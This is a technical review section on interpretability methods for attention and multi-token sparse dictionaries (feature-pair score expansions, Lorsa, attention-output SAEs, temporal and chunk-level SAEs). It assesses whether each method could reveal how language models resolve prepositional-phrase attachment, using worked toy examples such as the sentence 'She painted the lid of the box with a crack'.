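To score an earlier token $s$ from token $t$, an attention head multiplies $\mathbf{x}_t$ by one matrix to get a query and $\mathbf{x}_s$ by another to get a key. The score is their dot product, divided by the square root of the number of entries in the query, $d$:

$$S_{ts} = \frac{(W_Q\mathbf{x}_t)\cdot(W_K\mathbf{x}_s)}{\sqrt{d}} = \mathbf{x}_t^\top W_{QK}\,\mathbf{x}_s, \qquad W_{QK} = \frac{W_Q^\top W_K}{\sqrt{d}}$$

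The softmax function then converts the scores into attention weights that sum to one:

$$\alpha_{ts} = \frac{e^{S_{ts}}}{\sum_{u \le t} e^{S_{tu}}}$$

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, split the score into contributions from SAE features. An SAE describes each vector as $\mathbf{x} = \mathbf{b} + \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_i + \boldsymbol{\varepsilon}$, where $\boldsymbol{\varepsilon}$ is the part it fails to reconstruct. Substituting this for both vectors and multiplying out gives

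$$S_{ts} = \sum_i\sum_j f_i(\mathbf{x}_t)\,f_j(\mathbf{x}_s)\,w_{ij} + (\text{terms with } \mathbf{b} \text{ or } \boldsymbol{\varepsilon}), \qquad w_{ij} = \mathbf{d}_i^\top W_{QK}\,\mathbf{d}_j .$$

Each $w_{ij}$ is a fixed number for a given head and pair of features. The product $f_i f_j w_{ij}$ is a pair feature, since it is zero unless feature $i$ is active at $t$ and feature $j$ is active at $s$. In models with rotary position embeddings, which rotate queries and keys according to their positions, $w_{ij}$ also depends on the distance between the tokens.

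The 100 million pair-specific features counted earlier were a problem because a dictionary would have to learn each one from examples. Here the pair weights don't have to be learned separately, because they can be computed from the feature directions and the head's own matrices. Even pairs that never occurred together in training therefore have a weight. A dictionary of 131,072 features has about 17 billion pairs per head, but if 128 features are active at each token, at most $128^2 = 16{,}384$ pairs contribute to any one score.

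For example, take the token "with" in "She painted the lid of the box with a crack". Suppose a "preposition" feature has the value 1 at "with", an "object noun" feature has the value 1 at "lid" and "box", and a "verb" feature has the value 1 at "painted". As in Pythia, the object noun feature also covers nouns after prepositions. Let the weight be 4 for preposition and object noun, 1 for preposition and verb, and 0 for all other pairs.

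| Token | Score from "with" | Attention weight |
|---|---|---|
| painted | 1 | 0.02 |
| lid | 4 | 0.47 |
| box | 4 | 0.47 |
| each of the other five | 0 | 0.01 |

The pair of role features picks out the two candidate nouns but can't distinguish between them under either reading, because both nouns have the same feature with the same value.

The example also shows a limit of the expansion. In "She painted the box with a crack", the score for "box" is still 4, but its attention weight rises to 0.91 because "lid" is no longer in the sentence. The feature pairs explain a token's score, but its weight also depends on the scores of all the other tokens. Kamath and colleagues acknowledge this, and they have no automatic way to find the competing tokens that matter.

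### Breaking the tie

A head could favour the nearer noun, but it would then attend more to "box" under both readings. To follow the intended reading, the head needs information that distinguishes the nouns according to that reading.

Suppose the text first says that the box has a crack. When the model reaches the second mention of "box", attention can copy a feature for cracks to that token. At the final "crack", the head can then use another pair, which has the crack feature on both sides. If the role features still give each noun a score of 4 and this pair adds 2 to the score for "box", then "box" gets $e^2 \approx 7.4$ times as much attention as "lid".

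This needn't require a separate rule for every property. If $W_{QK}$ leaves a group of directions roughly unchanged, any property at the modifier will score highly with the same property at a noun, so the head would handle both chips and cracks. The toy transformer with additive bindings similarly matches a query to a stored address. A pair that behaved like this across many nouns and properties would meet the highest grade described earlier, because it would be reusable and specify both ends of the link.

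*Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (Lee, Belinkov and colleagues, 2026) studied how real heads break ties of this kind. Each text described nine objects in nine labelled boxes and ended with a question about which box held one of the objects. Because all nine labels are the same kind of item, a head that only looked for box labels could not distinguish between them.

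To isolate one signal, they averaged the product of query $\mathbf{q}$ and key $\mathbf{k}$ over pairs that match on a property, then subtracted the average over pairs that don't:

$$\Delta C = \mathbb{E}[\mathbf{q}\mathbf{k}^\top \mid \text{match}] - \mathbb{E}[\mathbf{q}\mathbf{k}^\top \mid \text{no match}]$$

The main directions of this matrix show where the queries and keys encode the property. In nine heads of Llama 3.1 8B, order of mention usually took up two or three dimensions, and the identity of the object took up nine or ten. Swapping either the order or the identity component between the keys of the right box and another box moved some of the attention to the other box. Swapping both moved most of it, and swapping random components of the same size moved almost none.

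These heads therefore combine order with word identity, much as Gur-Arieh and colleagues found for the vectors that carry a question. But a list of boxes isn't a syntactic structure, and the researcher has to choose the property in advance. One could apply the method to the painter sentence by labeling the pair of "crack" and the noun that has the crack as a match, and the pair of "crack" and the other noun as a non-match. If the resulting directions also worked for jars and covers, that would be good evidence for a reusable code.

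### Frozen attention in transcoder circuits

Researchers use transcoders to draw circuits, which are graphs of how features influence one another. These graphs usually take the attention weights as given. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* describes the standard procedure. The researcher replaces each feedforward layer with its transcoder, adds an error term so that the output stays the same, and holds the attention weights and the normalisation scaling factors constant for the text being analysed. Every effect of one feature on another is then linear and easy to calculate.

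For a feature $i$ at token $s$ and a feature $j$ at token $t$ in the next layer, the part of the effect that passes through attention is roughly

$$f_i(\mathbf{x}_s)\sum_h \alpha^h_{ts}\;\mathbf{e}_j \cdot M_h\mathbf{d}_i ,$$

where $M_h$ is the matrix that head $h$ applies to the information it moves, and $\mathbf{e}_j$ is the pattern to which feature $j$ responds. The formula contains the weights $\alpha^h_{ts}$ but not the query-key scores that produced them.

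For the painter sentence, such a graph might show that a feature at "box" activates a feature at "crack". It wouldn't show why the head attended to "box" instead of "lid", and the model would settle the attachment at that step. It would also leave out the influence of a feature that mainly changes where a later token attends.

Kamath and colleagues say that this omission makes the graphs useless for many prompts. One of their examples is "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which Claude 3.5 Haiku continues with "Sally". The original graph strongly linked the first "Sally" to the output but didn't show why the model attended to that word.

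Adding the scores to a transcoder graph is difficult because features may be several layers apart. With 32 heads per layer, information crossing three layers can in each layer pass through any one head or bypass attention, which gives $33^3 = 35{,}937$ routes before counting the token positions it could pass through. Kamath and colleagues avoid this by using SAEs at every layer, so that each link passes through at most one attention layer, but effects through the feedforward layers are then no longer linear.

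### Proposals for attention units

Kamath and colleagues apply their expansion to existing SAEs. An earlier approach trains the features of a bilinear query-key dictionary specifically to reproduce attention weights. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a third approach, low-rank sparse attention (Lorsa). In *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) instead train SAEs on the heads' outputs.

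| Proposal | Training objective | Unit | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query-key dictionary | Reproduce the attention weights using few feature pairs | A query feature and a key feature | GPT-2 Small |
| Kamath and colleagues | None beyond that of the SAEs | A query feature and a key feature | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
| Lorsa | Predict an attention layer's output using few small heads | A head that writes in one direction | Pythia-160M, Llama 3.1 8B |
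| Attention-output SAEs | Reconstruct the heads' combined output using few features | A feature at one token | Several, including GPT-2 Small and Gemma-2B |

The query-key dictionary targets attention weights because most differences between low scores don't matter. A token with a score of −8 and one with a score of −12 both get almost no attention if another token scores 4. The method trains one dictionary for queries and one for keys, then learns a mask that removes unnecessary feature pairs. In three layers of GPT-2 Small, the mask could remove more than 99.9% of the possible combinations of a feature pair and a head while reproducing the attention weights well. If that holds more generally, a researcher looking for syntactic attachment would have far fewer pairs to inspect.

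Kamath and colleagues give the best causal evidence for particular feature pairs. In the "Aunt Sally" text, the heads that retrieve "Sally" respond to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. When the researchers removed the aunt-or-uncle features at "Sally" only from the query-key scores, the model predicted generic aunt names instead. To get this effect, they had to intervene on roughly 3–10% of all heads. Other heads seem to compensate for the change, because the researchers needed to intervene on less than half as many heads when they froze the attention of the rest.

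Another of their examples resembles the choice between "saw" and "notch". When the model is asked whether the colour of a banana is yellow, it uses some heads whose scores rise when the two words fit together and others whose scores rise when they don't. Replacing a "yellow" feature with a "red" one on the query side of these heads changed the answer from "Yes" to "No". Similar heads could detect that a notch is a plausible property of a beam and so favour attaching the phrase to "beam". But plausibility isn't the same as attachment. In the painter sentence, a lid and a box could both have a crack, so these heads wouldn't favour either noun.

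Lorsa replaces each attention layer with thousands of small heads, of which only the $K$ most active write to any one token. It responds to a problem that He and colleagues call attention superposition, in which one head does several unrelated jobs and one job is spread over several heads. A small head $h$ has the value

$$z^h_t = \sum_{s \le t} \alpha^h_{ts}\,(\mathbf{w}^h \cdot \mathbf{x}_s)$$

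at token $t$, where $\mathbf{w}^h$ is the direction it responds to at earlier tokens. It multiplies a single output direction by this value. The terms of the sum show how much each earlier word contributed, so a head that was active at "crack" could point directly to "box".

A small head writes in only one direction, so it can't copy whichever noun it attends to. It could turn the direction for "box" at one token into an "attaches to 'box'" direction at another, but "lid" would need a different small head. These noun-specific directions correspond to the echo features produced by additive binding. Lorsa can represent a family of such heads with fairly few parameters because groups of small heads share their query and key matrices. For Llama 3.1 8B, it has about 32,000 small heads per layer but only 256 sets of these matrices.

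He and colleagues acknowledge that the sharing is also a weakness, because it is unclear whether the heads in a group can be interpreted separately. Performance fell when they gave the queries and keys fewer dimensions, which suggests that one query feature and one key feature may not be enough to describe a head's attention. Most of the small heads were inactive. In Pythia-160M, automated interpretability scores were higher for Lorsa than for SAEs in six of 24 comparisons, lower in three and about equal in the rest.

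Lorsa's attention heads include cleaner versions of several known kinds, such as induction heads, which continue a repeated sequence. Others handle arithmetic. In "36+62=", three small heads carry information about the first number to the final token. Each covers a range of values or a set of last digits, and together they identify 36. Syntactic attachment could also be split across heads in this way, with no single head specifying which word another word attaches to.

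Attention-output SAEs come closest to ordinary dictionaries. Each feature has a value at one token, which the researcher can trace back to earlier words. Before the ReLU, and leaving out constants, that value is

$$\sum_{s \le t}\sum_h \alpha^h_{ts}\,\mathbf{e}_{i,h}\cdot\mathbf{v}^h_s ,$$

where $\mathbf{e}_{i,h}$ is the part of feature $i$'s encoder that applies to head $h$ and $\mathbf{v}^h_s$ is what that head takes from token $s$. A feature at "crack" could thus turn out to depend mostly on "box". But the attention weights are again treated as constants, so this method can show where the information came from without explaining why.

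Kissane and colleagues could interpret about 80% of the features they sampled from GPT-2 Small, including features for an expected repetition of a word and for being inside a question. They describe many features in the first few layers as syntactic, but their examples are features for single tokens and two-token sequences. *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (2025) describes attention features by rules over query and key features, such as "Vancouver" followed later by "speaks" predicting "English". It notes that a feature active after adjectives could use position to choose which word to check and meaning to recognise it as an adjective.

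None of the four proposals appears to have a published test on attachment. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) cites work that applied circuits of sparse features to subject–verb agreement, but agreement doesn't require a choice between two attachments of the same phrase. Tools for testing attachment now exist. Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* combines Lorsa with transcoders for the open model Qwen3-1.7B and lists the query and key features that contribute most to a small head's attention. A researcher could enter both versions of the painter sentence and see whether any pair of these features distinguishes them.

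### "With" phrases in Gemma-2

Arnold and Gröbner studied the choice between a tool and an attribute directly, but with whole attention heads rather than sparse features. Each of their 100 prompts, described earlier, contains a tool and an attribute followed by an unfinished sentence such as "The carpenter cuts the beam with a", which Gemma-2 usually completes with the tool.

They first measured how much each of the model's 208 heads directly raises the score of one word relative to the other, by taking the dot product of the head's output with each word's output vector and subtracting one result from the other. One head in layer 0, the first layer, consistently had the largest effect, and it raised the tool's score relative to the other word's. Most feedforward layers did not consistently raise either word's score relative to the other's. A few neurons in the first feedforward layer did,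 but their effects were about a tenth as large as those of the heads.

Arnold and Gröbner then multiplied the head's value vectors by numbers from −1 to −5, which reverses the head's contribution and in most cases enlarges it.

| Continuation | Normal model | With the head rescaled |
|---|---|---|
| Tool, such as "saw" | 75% | 33% |
| Attribute, such as "notch" | 4% | 36% |
| Another word | 21% | 31% |

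This is a large effect for a change to one head, and rescaling other heads had much weaker effects. But it is doubtful that the head controls attachment. Both candidate words appear earlier in the prompt, and Arnold and Gröbner say the task amounts to copying one of them. The tool always comes first, so the head might favour whichever noun comes first. Reversing the opening sentences would test this.

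The head is in the first layer, which is a stronger reason for doubt. Each token's vector there represents only the word itself, because attention has not yet added any context. Every prompt ends in "a", so the head's query at the final token is always the same, apart from position. The head can respond to which words came earlier and how far away they are, but not to whether "a" follows "cuts the beam with" or whether the notch belongs to the beam. It could easily promote words for tools without representing any syntactic link. But rescaling the head changes the input to the 25 layers above, so part of the effect could still come from later steps that involve attachment.

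The categories don't always match the attachments either. One prompt ends in "The nurse treats the arm with a", where the tool is "syringe" and the attribute is "vaccine". Changing the answer from "syringe" to "vaccine" counts as a switch to the attribute, but the phrase attaches to "treats" in both cases. The same is true of "The chef decorates the cake with a", which can end in "syringe" or "frosting". The results also don't show which attachment the other words (31%) imply.

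The small feedforward effects need similar caution, because the method measures only what a layer adds directly to the final scores and misses any effect it has through later attention heads. *On the Emergence and Test-Time Use of Structural Information* (2026) used a broader measure, setting the output of each head or feedforward layer to zero while a model carried out syntactic transformations. Feedforward layers accounted for 65% of the total effect and attention for 35%, and no single head was indispensable. The tasks differ, so this doesn't contradict the Gemma-2 result, but it makes it unlikely that one head is a general mechanism for syntax.

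The relative clauses from the previous section would be a better test, because neither "was" nor "were" appears earlier in "She painted the lids of the box that". If rescaling the head also changed which noun the verb agreed with in those clauses, copying would be a much less plausible explanation.

### Whether an attention weight is a syntactic link

An attention weight needn't correspond to a grammatical relation. Some heads attend heavily to the first token of a text regardless of the sentence. After the first layer, a token's vector also contains information from other words, so "crack" could receive information about "box" by attending to "with". A large weight on "with" would then help connect "crack" to "box", and the lack of a direct link between them wouldn't show that the model had failed to represent the attachment.

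*Do Attention Heads in BERT Track Syntactic Dependencies?* (Htut, Phang and colleagues, 2019) compared attention weights with dependency trees. Some heads in BERT-style models recovered particular types of dependency significantly better than simple baselines, but no head recovered whole trees significantly better than a trivial baseline. Even when a head's weights match a relation, the match doesn't show that the model uses the relation.

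Causal tests answer part of this objection by showing that a model relies on a particular link. Sharma and colleagues, for example, blocked attention from verbs to their subjects. Such tests are still uncommon. *The Grammar of Transformers* (Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda, 2026) reviewed 337 articles on syntax in transformers and found that only 19% used interventions.

Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023), in *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, argue that interventions on a finished model can mislead, because a component may seem essential only through its entanglement with others. They therefore intervened while training BERT, adding a term to the loss:

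$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{BERT}} + \lambda\sum_i\sum_{j \in D(i)} \gamma(i,j)$$

Here $D(i)$ is the set of words that depend on word $i$, and $\gamma(i,j)$ is the largest attention weight between words $i$ and $j$. A positive $\lambda$ discourages attention along syntactic links, and a negative $\lambda$ encourages it.

In ordinary training, attention heads that follow syntactic links appeared abruptly, and accuracy on a test of English grammar rose soon afterwards. When Chen and colleagues discouraged attention along these links throughout training, this rise never occurred. But encouraging syntactic attention throughout training helped the model early on and hurt it later, while discouraging it for only the first 3,000 steps gave a better model for a while. Across ordinary training runs with different random starting points, the amount of syntactic attention didn't correlate with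 ability.

The experiment is good evidence that BERT needs to attend along syntactic links to learn grammar. It is weaker evidence that the weights represent those links, because the penalty also cuts off useful information from words that are often nearby. Penalising attention to unlinked words at the same distances would help distinguish the two explanations.

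## Dictionaries trained on several tokens at once

The attention methods mostly start from dictionaries trained on single tokens and combine their features afterwards. Researchers can also involve several tokens in the training itself, and they do so with two quite different aims. One is to find features that persist over a stretch of text, such as "this passage is about home repairs". The other is to find features that express a relation between particular words, such as "'crack' attaches to 'lid'". Almost all the published work on cross-token dictionaries pursues the first aim, so its successes say little about attachment. (Crosscoders pursue neither, despite their name. As *fmxcoders* (2026) explains, they encode several layers together, but for one token at a time. Menon and colleagues paired tokens in training to give features an effect on the output.)

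### Paying for the same feature at every token

The case for persistent features starts from the sparsity penalty. An ordinary SAE pays for a feature at every token where the feature is active, so a property of a whole passage costs it a separate payment at each word. With the penalty of $\lambda = 0.4$ from an earlier example, the best code shrinks every value by 0.2 and drops anything smaller. Suppose a passage of 100 tokens has a topic direction of size 0.15 at every token, and a single word in it has a direction of size 1. The SAE then keeps the word's direction and drops the topic at all 100 tokens. Yet the topic accounts for more of the activation vectors in total, with $100 \times 0.15^2 = 2.25$ compared with $1^2 = 1$. If the SAE could pay once for the whole passage, it would choose the value $f$ that minimises

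$$100\,(0.15 - f)^2 + 0.4f,$$

which is 0.148, so it would keep the topic almost in full.

This complaint is reasonable for topics but doesn't apply to attachment. If a model records at "crack" that the phrase attaches to "lid", the record may occupy a single token, so it counts only once against sparsity in an ordinary SAE. Correcting the bias towards local features could therefore make a dictionary worse at representing attachment.

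### Agreement between neighbouring tokens

Temporal SAEs, mentioned earlier, reward similar features at neighbouring tokens. In *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, a fifth of the features form a "high-level" group, intended for meaning and context, and the rest form an unconstrained "low-level" group. The training adds this loss, along with a mirror-image term:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{agree}} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\frac{\exp s\big(\mathbf{z}^{(i)}_t, \mathbf{z}^{(i)}_{t-1}\big)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}\exp s\big(\mathbf{z}^{(i)}_t, \mathbf{z}^{(j)}_{t-1}\big)}$$

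Here $\mathbf{z}^{(i)}_t$ is the list of high-level feature values at token $t$ of the $i$-th example in a training batch, and $s$ is the cosine similarity. The loss is small when neighbouring tokens have similar high-level features and tokens from different texts don't.

Temporal SAEs worked as designed in a test on Gemma-2-2b. The researchers trained classifiers on the features of several SAEs, using exam questions as text. The classifiers trained on Temporal SAE features were better than the others at identifying a question's subject area and which question a token came from, and about as good at identifying parts of speech.

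The only syntax these tests cover is parts of speech, which don't reveal attachment. "With" is a preposition and "crack" is a noun whichever object has the crack. The table shows how variations on the standard Temporal SAE changed the accuracy of classifiers limited to five features. The comparison uses a version for the smaller model Pythia-160m.

| Change to the training | Subject | Which question | Part of speech |
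|---|---|---|---|
| Compare with a random recent token | −0.02 | +0.11 | −0.10 |
| Put half the features in the high-level group | +0.02 | +0.09 | −0.08 |
| Put a tenth of the features in the high-level group | −0.01 | +0.01 | +0.01 |
| Penalise differences between neighbours, without comparing texts | −0.07 | −0.10 | +0.01 |

When the constraint covered more of the dictionary or reached further back, the features became better at identifying the text and worse at identifying the part of speech.

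Attachment should be at least as vulnerable, because it can change at one word. Suppose four topic features have the value 1 at both "a" and "crack", and a high-level feature for "attaches to the second noun back" is active only at "crack". The similarity of the two tokens is then

$$\frac{4}{\sqrt{4}\,\sqrt{5}} \approx 0.89,$$

and it would be 1 without the attachment feature. The comparison with other texts adds to the pressure. A reusable attachment feature is active in texts about lids, treaties and football, so it makes tokens from unrelated texts look more alike, which the loss penalises.

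The loss also does not compare the words that an attachment links. If the lid has the crack, "crack" belongs with "lid", six words earlier, and "box", the rejected candidate, comes between them. Encouraging "crack" to resemble "a" does not connect it to "lid". The loss might help a feature that stays active throughout a long modifying phrase, but that feature would mark which words are in the phrase, not the phrase's head word.

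The dictionary can still represent attachment, because the low-level group has no such constraint and can represent an attachment as well as an ordinary SAE of the same size could. The most we can expect from this training is that it doesn't make the dictionary worse at representing attachment.

### Splitting each vector into a predictable part and a new part

*Priors in Time* makes a more general criticism, that SAEs assume the features at different tokens to be independent. The argument treats an SAE's training as a search for the most probable features given the activation vectors. The reconstruction error then measures how well the features explain the vectors, and the sparsity penalty $R$ plays the role of a prior, the probability of the features before one sees any vectors. Since the penalty is a sum over tokens, the prior is a product:

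$$P(\mathbf{z}_1, \dots, \mathbf{z}_T) \propto \prod_{t=1}^{T} \exp\big(-\lambda R(\mathbf{z}_t)\big)$$

Because this prior is a product of separate terms, it treats the features at "lid" as independent of those at "crack", so neither carries information about the other. Real activation vectors are far from independent. In the models studied, up to 80% of the variance of a token's vector lay in directions that the previous 500 tokens' vectors already spanned.

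The proof is correct, but it concerns the assumptions built into training, not what the trained features can express. An SAE will give similar vectors similar features even though its prior treats the vectors as unrelated. Attention can also have already written the attachment into the vector at "crack".

The proposed alternative, Temporal Feature Analysis, does use earlier tokens. It writes each vector as the sum of two parts built from the same dictionary $D$:

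$$\mathbf{x}_t \approx D\mathbf{z}_{p,t} + D\mathbf{z}_{n,t}$$

An attention step computes the predictable part, $\mathbf{z}_{p,t}$, by comparing the current token with the earlier ones and taking a weighted combination of their features. An ordinary sparse encoder then describes what is left over, which gives the new part:

$$\mathbf{z}_{n,t} = \mathrm{TopK}\big(D^\top(\mathbf{x}_t - D\mathbf{z}_{p,t})\big)$$

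On web text, this reconstructed Gemma-2-2b's vectors about as well as the best ordinary SAE did.

In principle, the attention step could record a relation. If it gave more weight to "lid" when the lid has the crack and more to "box" when the box has it, its weights would distinguish the readings. But the training doesn't require this, and in the published examples the weights form blocks that match parts of events in a story. When the current word settles an attachment, as "saw" and "notch" do, the attachment is also hard to predict from the earlier words, so much of it would probably appear in the new part, which works like an ordinary SAE.

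The predictable part isn't sparse, either. The penalty applies only to the new part, and about 2,000 directions contribute to the predictable one. Their contributions vary along only about 20 to 30 independent dimensions, so the predictable part has a simple structure, but a researcher can't read it as a short list of active features.

### The garden-path test

*Priors in Time* comes closest to testing attachment. It uses garden-path sentences such as "The old man the boat", in which "man" is a verb and "the old" is its subject, and groups the words of such sentences by the similarity of their features. Ordinary SAEs produced groupings that fitted the misleading reading, with "old man" as a phrase, while the predictable part produced groupings that fitted the correct reading.

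For a more systematic test, they had GPT-5 write 50 garden-path sentences and 50 unambiguous versions, such as "The sailors man the boat". They averaged the features over each sentence's subject, verb and object phrases and compared the averages. In the predictable part, the similarities between phrases were almost the same for both kinds of sentence. The sharp changes mentioned earlier appeared in ordinary SAEs and in the new part.

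*Priors in Time* concludes that Temporal Feature Analysis parses these sentences correctly, but the evidence doesn't support so strong a claim. The sentence could have continued differently:

- The old man the boat rescued was asleep.

Here "man" is a noun, and "the boat" is the subject of "rescued". The first five words are the same in both sentences, so a left-to-right model gives them the same vectors and features. A grouping of those five words therefore shows at most which reading the model favours so far, not that it has reached the correct parse.

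The stability of the predictable part also has more than one possible explanation. The method extracts what changes slowly, and a slowly changing code will make neighbouring phrases look similar in almost any sentence, whatever its structure. Replacing "old" with "sailors" removes the ambiguity but also changes a word, so the code from a dictionary that responds to vocabulary would change too. Some of the unambiguous versions differ by an added comma instead, which makes the set harder to interpret. A fairer test would use the controls for vocabulary described earlier.

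Similar features at "man" and "boat" might suggest that the words belong together, but similarity is symmetric, so even a clear result wouldn't show which word depends on which. The researchers also didn't intervene on the features in this test. They trained all their SAEs themselves because existing ones had given wildly inconsistent results, so another dictionary for the same model might behave differently on these sentences.

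They did intervene in an experiment on relations that exist only in the text. They placed nine unrelated words on a three-by-three grid and gave the model a 500-word random walk between neighbouring squares. After enough of the walk, the model began to predict grid neighbours of the current word, and the predictable part reproduced the grid's layout. When the researchers moved the predictable part from the current word's position in this layout to another word's position, the model's predictions changed as expected for four of the nine words. Ordinary SAEs gave essentially no such control. This is causal evidence that a code built from earlier tokens can capture relations between words. But the researchers found the layout with principal components of a dense code, and they identified no feature for "next to" or for a particular neighbour.

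### Averages over turns and chunks

A more direct way to get features of a whole passage is to average the activation vectors before encoding them. Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026), in *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*, do this for each turn of a conversation:

$$\bar{\mathbf{x}} = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{t \in T}\mathbf{x}_t$$

Their dictionary represented the answer "The highest number below 100 that does not contain the digit 9 is 95" with a feature for wrong answers to puzzles about digits. An ordinary SAE's most active features represented numbers and digits but not the error.

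Der and colleagues compare averaging to a low-pass filter, which keeps what changes slowly and discards detail specific to individual tokens. Their dictionary reconstructed averaged vectors with a relative error of 0.097, but its error on individual tokens was 1.799, worse than the score of 1 for an SAE that always outputs zero. An ordinary SAE scored 0.162.

The chunk-level SAEs of September 2026 apply the same idea to ordinary text. *Beyond Token Scale* takes two neighbouring passages from a document, of 32 to 512 tokens each, and runs the model on them separately. If $\boldsymbol{\mu}_A$ and $\boldsymbol{\mu}_B$ are their average vectors and $\hat{\mathbf{y}}$ is the dictionary's output, then the two basic versions minimise, apart from a term that revives inactive features,

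$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{mean}} = \lVert \hat{\mathbf{y}}(\boldsymbol{\mu}_A) - \boldsymbol{\mu}_A \rVert^2, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{cross}} = \lVert \hat{\mathbf{y}}(\boldsymbol{\mu}_A) - \boldsymbol{\mu}_B \rVert^2.$$

Mean-Chunk reconstructs the passage's average. Cross-Chunk predicts the neighbouring passage's average and is also trained in the reverse direction. A third version, Joint-Chunk, does both.

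On a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model, 34.8% of randomly sampled Mean-Chunk features stood for a stable concept that no surface rule explained, compared with 17.2% for an ordinary SAE. After the researchers removed cues such as "wait", Mean-Chunk detected 66% of the passages in which a writer backtracks, while token-level SAEs detected under 5%. Cross-Chunk was best at matching passages from the same document that shared few words, with the right passage in its top five 77.0% of the time, compared with 64.1% for the best token-level SAE, a Temporal one. These improvements are large, but they all concern the content of passages.

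For attachment, averaging removes what a dictionary would need. Consider a sentence with two ambiguous phrases:

- She painted the lid of the box with a crack and the cover of the jar with a chip.

Suppose the model marks each phrase with one of two directions, $\mathbf{a}_{\text{near}}$ for attachment to the nearer noun and $\mathbf{a}_{\text{far}}$ for the farther one. If the lid has the crack and the jar has the chip, the average over $n$ tokens includes

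$$\frac{\mathbf{a}_{\text{far}} + \mathbf{a}_{\text{near}}}{n}.$$

If the box has the crack and the cover has the chip, the average includes exactly the same sum, so no dictionary could use that part of the average to tell these readings apart. Directions for particular head words, such as "attaches to 'lid'", would survive the averaging, but the average wouldn't show what attaches to the lid. These directions would also be weak, since averaging shrinks a direction present at only one token in a chunk of 32 to about 3% of its size.

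The problem is worse when a dictionary is trained to predict the next passage, as in Cross-Chunk training. Whether a crack is in the lid or the box hardly affects the average vector of the next 32 or more tokens, so this training does little to preserve the distinction.

Der and colleagues also tried to keep both scales, using a nested SAE in which half the features learn to reconstruct the average and all the features together reconstruct each token. Its error on individual tokens was 0.167, almost as low as the ordinary SAE's, so it probably retains most of the ordinary SAE's information about attachment without adding any relational information.

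Another of their designs encodes the average in one dictionary and each token's deviation from it, $\mathbf{x}_t - \bar{\mathbf{x}}$, in a second. Subtracting the average removes what the tokens in the turn share, so the second dictionary is trained on their differences. But each difference is between a word and the whole turn, whereas attachment requires comparing two words.

### Differences between two tokens

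The proposal by Wattenberg and Viégas, mentioned earlier, is to train a dictionary on exactly that comparison, which they suggest might yield "relation features". The simplest version would keep the usual loss and change the input:

$$\mathcal{L} = \big\lVert (\mathbf{x}_i - \mathbf{x}_j) - \hat{\boldsymbol{\delta}}_{ij} \big\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_k f_k(\mathbf{x}_i - \mathbf{x}_j)\,\lVert\mathbf{d}_k\rVert$$

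Here $\hat{\boldsymbol{\delta}}_{ij}$ is the reconstructed difference. Each $f_k$ is a true pair feature, because its value depends on two tokens.

The four coordinates used earlier to illustrate the structural probe show how this could work. A fifth coordinate, added at the front, represents the topic of the text and has the value 5 at every word. "Lid" is then (5, 0, 0, 0, 0) and "box" is (5, 1, 1, 0, 0). "Crack" is (5, 0, 0, 1, 1) if the lid has the crack and (5, 1, 1, 1, 1) if the box has it.

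| Difference | If the lid has the crack | If the box has the crack |
|---|---|---|
| crack − lid | (0, 0, 0, 1, 1) | (0, 1, 1, 1, 1) |
| crack − box | (0, −1, −1, 1, 1) | (0, 0, 0, 1, 1) |

The topic cancels in every difference. The difference between "crack" and its head noun is (0, 0, 0, 1, 1) whichever noun it modifies, and it could be the same for chips and jars. A dictionary feature with this direction would mean "modifies this noun through a preposition".

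That feature alone wouldn't identify the right pair. The other two differences contain the same pattern, plus or minus the step from "lid" to "box". The correct difference lies halfway between them, so, as with the numbered nouns earlier, an ordinary ReLU feature can't be active only on it. A researcher would have to look for the pair in which the relation feature is active and the features for the extra step are not.

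No one appears to have published results from such a dictionary, and there are several reasons to expect difficulties.

The example leaves out the words themselves, which would not cancel when one vector is subtracted from the other. *Tokenized SAEs* reports that a token's activation vector stays very similar to the vector the model computes for that word on its own, in every model and layer tested. So the difference between the vectors at "crack" and "lid" would largely be the difference between the vectors for those two words on their own. Because feature values can't be negative, a dictionary would need one feature for each word as the first of the pair and another for each word as the second. With 10,000 words, that makes 20,000 features before it has learned any relation. Subtracting each word's average vector beforehand might help.

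*A polar coordinate system represents syntax in large language models* (Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues, 2024) provides the best evidence on what such differences contain. The researchers took pairs of linked words from an English treebank and tested whether the differences for the same type of relation, such as subject or object, point in similar directions. Their score is the probability that two relations of the same type are more alike in direction than two of different types, so chance is 50%. The raw differences scored 80%. The researchers think this is probably because nouns, verbs and other parts of speech cluster in different places, so a verb minus a noun looks much the same in every sentence. Training a linear map to bring out relation types raised the score to 95%. The same kind of map scored 50% when trained on a randomly initialised model.

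So the relation type is present, but separating it from the rest took labelled examples. A dictionary would have to do this without labels, and its loss doesn't favour features for relations over features for words. The 95% also applies only to words already known to be linked. In the painter sentence, "crack" would have the same type of relation to "lid" as to "box", so knowing the type doesn't determine the attachment. To recover whole trees, Diego-Simón and colleagues combined the directions with the structural probe's distances. The combined method found the right link, direction and type for 62.9% of relations in Llama 2 7B and 70.2% in BERT-large.

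A plain difference may also be the wrong comparison. Wattenberg and Viégas mention a more general form in which a relation holds when $\mathbf{x}_i \approx A\mathbf{x}_j + \mathbf{b}$, with $A$ and $\mathbf{b}$ fixed for that relation. The difference is then

$$\mathbf{x}_i - \mathbf{x}_j \approx (A - I)\,\mathbf{x}_j + \mathbf{b},$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. It isolates $\mathbf{b}$ only if $A$ is close to $I$. Otherwise the content of the second word remains.

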